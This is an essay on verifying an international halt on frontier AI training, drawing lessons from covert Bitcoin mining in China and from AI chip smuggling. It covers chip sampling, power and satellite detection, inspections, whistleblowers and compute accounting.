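*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early plan with three checks. Each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of whatever part of the model was in its memory. The chip's owner would record every training run in enough detail for inspectors to confirm that the record explains the saved copies. Governments would also monitor the chip supply so that nobody could build a secret stock. Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If 1% of a data centre's chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

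Such sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, some of which could also find undeclared sites. A government could use satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence without the suspected country's permission. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require access, and chips can report their own location or use only if manufacturers cooperate.

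In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think states could fairly soon start using the layers that rely on people. The technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a determined state.

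The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superhuman AI, published the strictest of these plans in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. It would also prohibit keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site. Four of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* set a threshold for banned training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

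With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to find very small sites. The table assumes that each H100e contributes 5.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day and draws between 1 kilowatt (the figure in *How to Catch a GPU*) and 2.1 kilowatts (the figure for the Horinger data centre).

| Hidden chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Mining site of similar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 16–34 kilowatts | 3.4 years | Two of Lee's rural houses |
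| 54 H100e | 54–113 kilowatts | 1 year | The fake charging station in Guangzhou |
| 10,000 H100e | 10–21 megawatts | 2 days | Ben's larger dam site |

Miners ran sites of all these sizes after the ban. The authorities took about six weeks to find the one in Guangzhou, even though it was in a large city with metered power.

### Self-reports failed when the rules changed

The location data that mining pools gave to Cambridge tracked real movements of miners before the ban but showed no hashrate in China just after it. A reporting system may therefore produce accurate declarations through years of trials, when nobody has a reason to lie, and still fail in the first month of a halt.

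Company statements about AI data centres can be unreliable even without a ban. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares official information with satellite images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee. Activity on the ground did not always match the announcements.

The best time to collect records is therefore before anyone expects a halt. Sellers and customs offices already hold invoices and shipping papers, and a company that later wants to hide chips can't easily change other people's copies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends two steps that don't require a treaty. The US export-control bureau would keep track of where American chips are sold, and the United States would prepare verification measures through its AI dialogue with China.

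Chips could also provide better location data than mining pools did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes how servers around the world could roughly locate a chip by timing its replies. A proxy can make a miner in Sichuan appear to a pool to be in Frankfurt, but it can only add delay, so it can't make a chip look closer to a server than it is. The method depends on a secret key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Inspectors would also have to treat a chip that stopped answering as possibly missing.

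Mining gives a reason for caution about relying on chips to report forbidden uses. Wasil and colleagues cite Nvidia graphics cards that could detect Ethereum mining as the closest precedent for such chips. Nvidia introduced the cards in 2021 to slow this mining, and by May 2022 miners had software that removed the limit. A government would have far more resources than those miners to defeat a restriction on its AI chips.

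### Electricity, satellites and network traffic

The power use of a mine or an AI data centre is easy to see at the nearest substation but not in national statistics. Electricity records can't show which of the two a customer is running. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an American government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, and any of them could look like a data centre from meter readings alone.

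There may also be no meter to check. Wasil and colleagues list placing a data centre inside a power plant as a way to avoid energy monitoring. Ben's mine at a leased hydropower plant shows that this is practical for a load of several megawatts, at least when the plant's owner cooperates.

Power limits also become less effective over time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that AI chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After three years, a site with new chips could do about four times as much computing with the same power. Mining hardware has also become more efficient, so Chinese miners have probably raised their hashrate above its old level while using less electricity.

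Satellites play almost no part in published accounts of covert mining, so the evidence on how well they detect sites comes from data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* describes an automated classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Large sites need cooling towers, which look out of place on a small building, but the cooling equipment of a one-megawatt site could belong to a hospital or a supermarket.

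By that measure, the average mining project found in Shimian, at about 8.5 megawatts, would be near the limit of what satellites can detect. The mine in Fuzhou would have been well above that limit, but a picture would not have exposed it. City officials showed the building to visitors and called it a supercomputing centre. Satellites can find a suspicious building, but someone has to go inside to confirm what it is used for.

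Network traffic was the most productive source of leads in eastern China because ordinary miners connect to pools whose addresses are public. AI training has no equivalent of a mining pool. Almost all of its traffic stays on the data centre's internal network, and the operator can cut outside connections during a run. Dividing a project's chips among several sites makes each site harder to see from above, but the sites must keep exchanging updates, which creates long-distance traffic that a single site would not have.

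### Inspectors, local officials and insiders

Ben's power supplier and the city leader in Fuzhou each gave the authorities false information to protect a mine. Beijing could therefore have promised a foreign government in good faith that the Fuzhou site was not a mine.

A compute halt could run into the same problem. The draft treaty relies partly on each country's own police and intelligence agencies to find its chips. If foreign inspectors only review what Beijing reports, they will receive any false figures a city has given Beijing. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, although the mining record suggests this is one of the harder parts of checking a halt.

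Inspectors therefore need to reach sites without going through officials who benefit from them. Arms control offers precedents. Wasil and colleagues note that the New START treaty on nuclear weapons allowed 18 inspections a year, and that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows visits at short notice when one country suspects another. But 18 visits would not have covered the 48 mining projects found in Shimian County alone. Inspectors did much better when they had leads. In Zhejiang, they visited state bodies linked to suspect internet addresses and found deliberate mining at most of them.

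How much warning a site gets before an inspection also matters. In December 2025, many miners in Xinjiang apparently switched off when they heard that inspectors were coming and restarted within days. Switching off would be less useful for hiding AI work under Shavit's plan, because a chip would still hold records of work it had done months earlier. Under the draft treaty, an undeclared room with more than 16 H100e would break the rules even if everything were switched off, so the owner would have to move the chips before the visit.

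People exposed the largest mines more often than instruments detected them. A quarrel between business partners probably exposed the mine in Fuzhou, and operators who advertised on social media reportedly prompted the inspections in Xinjiang. This supports whistleblower programmes, especially ones that pay. Wasil and colleagues describe an American scheme that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties in financial cases. In one case, three people received a total of $83 million, more than 15 years of income from selling power to a 20-megawatt mine at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

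People in a secret government project would probably talk less than people in the mining trade, because the project would have no customers to attract and could choose loyal staff and threaten them with prison. Baker and colleagues expect the value of whistleblowers to depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large training project needs many specialists, which helps detection, but the mining cases don't show how often such people would talk.

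Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of catching a covert AI project. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario, presented as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superhuman AI until 2040. A follow-up, *Additional research for Plan A*, reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains very uncertain. We can't estimate the chance from the mining record either, because nobody knows how many mines the authorities failed to find.

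### AI has no public total

Outside observers can check Bitcoin mining against the network's public hashrate, which has no equivalent in AI. A covert miner can hide where a machine is, but the machine's work still counts towards this total. The total made it possible to show that Cambridge's figure of zero for China in August 2021 was almost certainly wrong.

A hidden training run adds nothing to any public count, because a laboratory can keep a finished model to itself, whereas miners must publish the blocks they find to be paid. Even if inspectors checked every declared data centre in a country, they would have no national total to compare with their results.

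The nearest substitute is the number of chips produced. *How to Catch a GPU*, using Epoch AI's data, gives a world total of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings. Further work could probably trace most of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. That is nearly 20,000 times as many as one project would need to reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

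Even a perfect chip count would reveal less than Bitcoin's hashrate does, because hashrate measures the work machines are doing. A chip count includes broken chips and chips in warehouses, and it doesn't distinguish chips used to answer customers' questions from chips used to train a forbidden model.

Inspectors could total the chip time at each declared site and check how it was used, a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator lists what every chip did, inspectors check the list, and the unexplained time must be too short for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100e and inspectors account for 99% of their time over 100 days. The remaining 1% is 10,000 chip-days, enough for 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the draft treaty's limit. If inspectors account for only 98%, the gap is just large enough for a violation. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, even the whole site could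 not exceed the limit in 100 days, so inspectors could tolerate much larger gaps.

### Supply control and the smuggling of AI chips

The 2021 ban left machine sales legal, so covert miners could keep replacing old machines with faster ones. Their success shows that covert mining can continue when a ban doesn't restrict the supply of machines, but it isn't evidence that supply controls fail.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but unlike Bitcoin mining, using the chips is legal for companies there. Buyers got around these export controls on a large scale.

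Epoch AI based its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e on two calculations. For the first, it added up public allegations about chips leaving legal supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. It adjusted for false reports and chips that never arrived, then assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The results are fairly close, but the calculations share some cases, and the detection rate is an educated guess that draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

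The allegations involve a few very large suppliers rather than thousands of small ones, and two cases make up almost nine tenths of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Large cases may be easier to discover, and many of these allegations remain unproven. Still, comparing purchases with a physical count, as a register would allow, revealed the gap of about 50,000 chips, though not where the missing chips were.

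Visits to buyers are not enough by themselves. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes an order of 2,400 chips, arranged by a broker, even though Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation because the order was so large. As in Fuzhou, visitors who see what they expect may learn little about where the equipment will end up.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged smuggling to China before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia now had a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, but that no company could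 stop it alone. He also denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Whatever the investigations find, Nvidia had the best sales records and still could not be sure where its chips had gone.

Fewer chips would probably escape a halt that Beijing sincerely supported than current smuggling suggests. Reselling controlled chips is legal in China, so brokers can advertise there much as sellers of mining machines could before 2026. A halt could make that trade illegal in China as well as abroad. But if Beijing wanted a secret project, the same brokers could supply it under official protection.

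Supporters of chip controls reply that AI chips are much easier to control than mining machines because they are fewer, more expensive and made by few companies. They are right about price. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts an H100 at $40,000, while a 140 TH/s mining machine costs about $4,200, including its share of the building, at Epoch AI's figure of $30 million per EH/s. The article also argues that cheap consumer chips are a poor substitute, because slow connections and limited memory waste much of their computing power. A high price keeps hobbyists out, but it also makes smuggling worthwhile. In one case that Epoch AI lists, about 2,000 chips that would cost $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million.

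Advanced AI chips are easier to track than Bitcoin mining machines mainly because large companies own most of them, not because there are fewer of them. If every machine on the Bitcoin network ran at 140 TH/s, there would have been about 7.4 million machines in late November 2026, compared with more than 20 million advanced AI chips.

The reply is strongest on production. A few manufacturers make most mining machines, and China could have used this to enforce its ban in 2021. Production of AI chips is even more concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory these chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the chips. Inspectors would be able to watch a handful of factories instead of searching thousands of possible hiding places.

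These bottlenecks give foreign governments less control over China as its own industry grows. Most new AI chips in China probably come from domestic manufacturers now, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well. Monitoring factories wouldn't locate the chips already in the country, and owners of smuggled chips have reason to keep them off any register. Seven of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include a register of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal chip trading.
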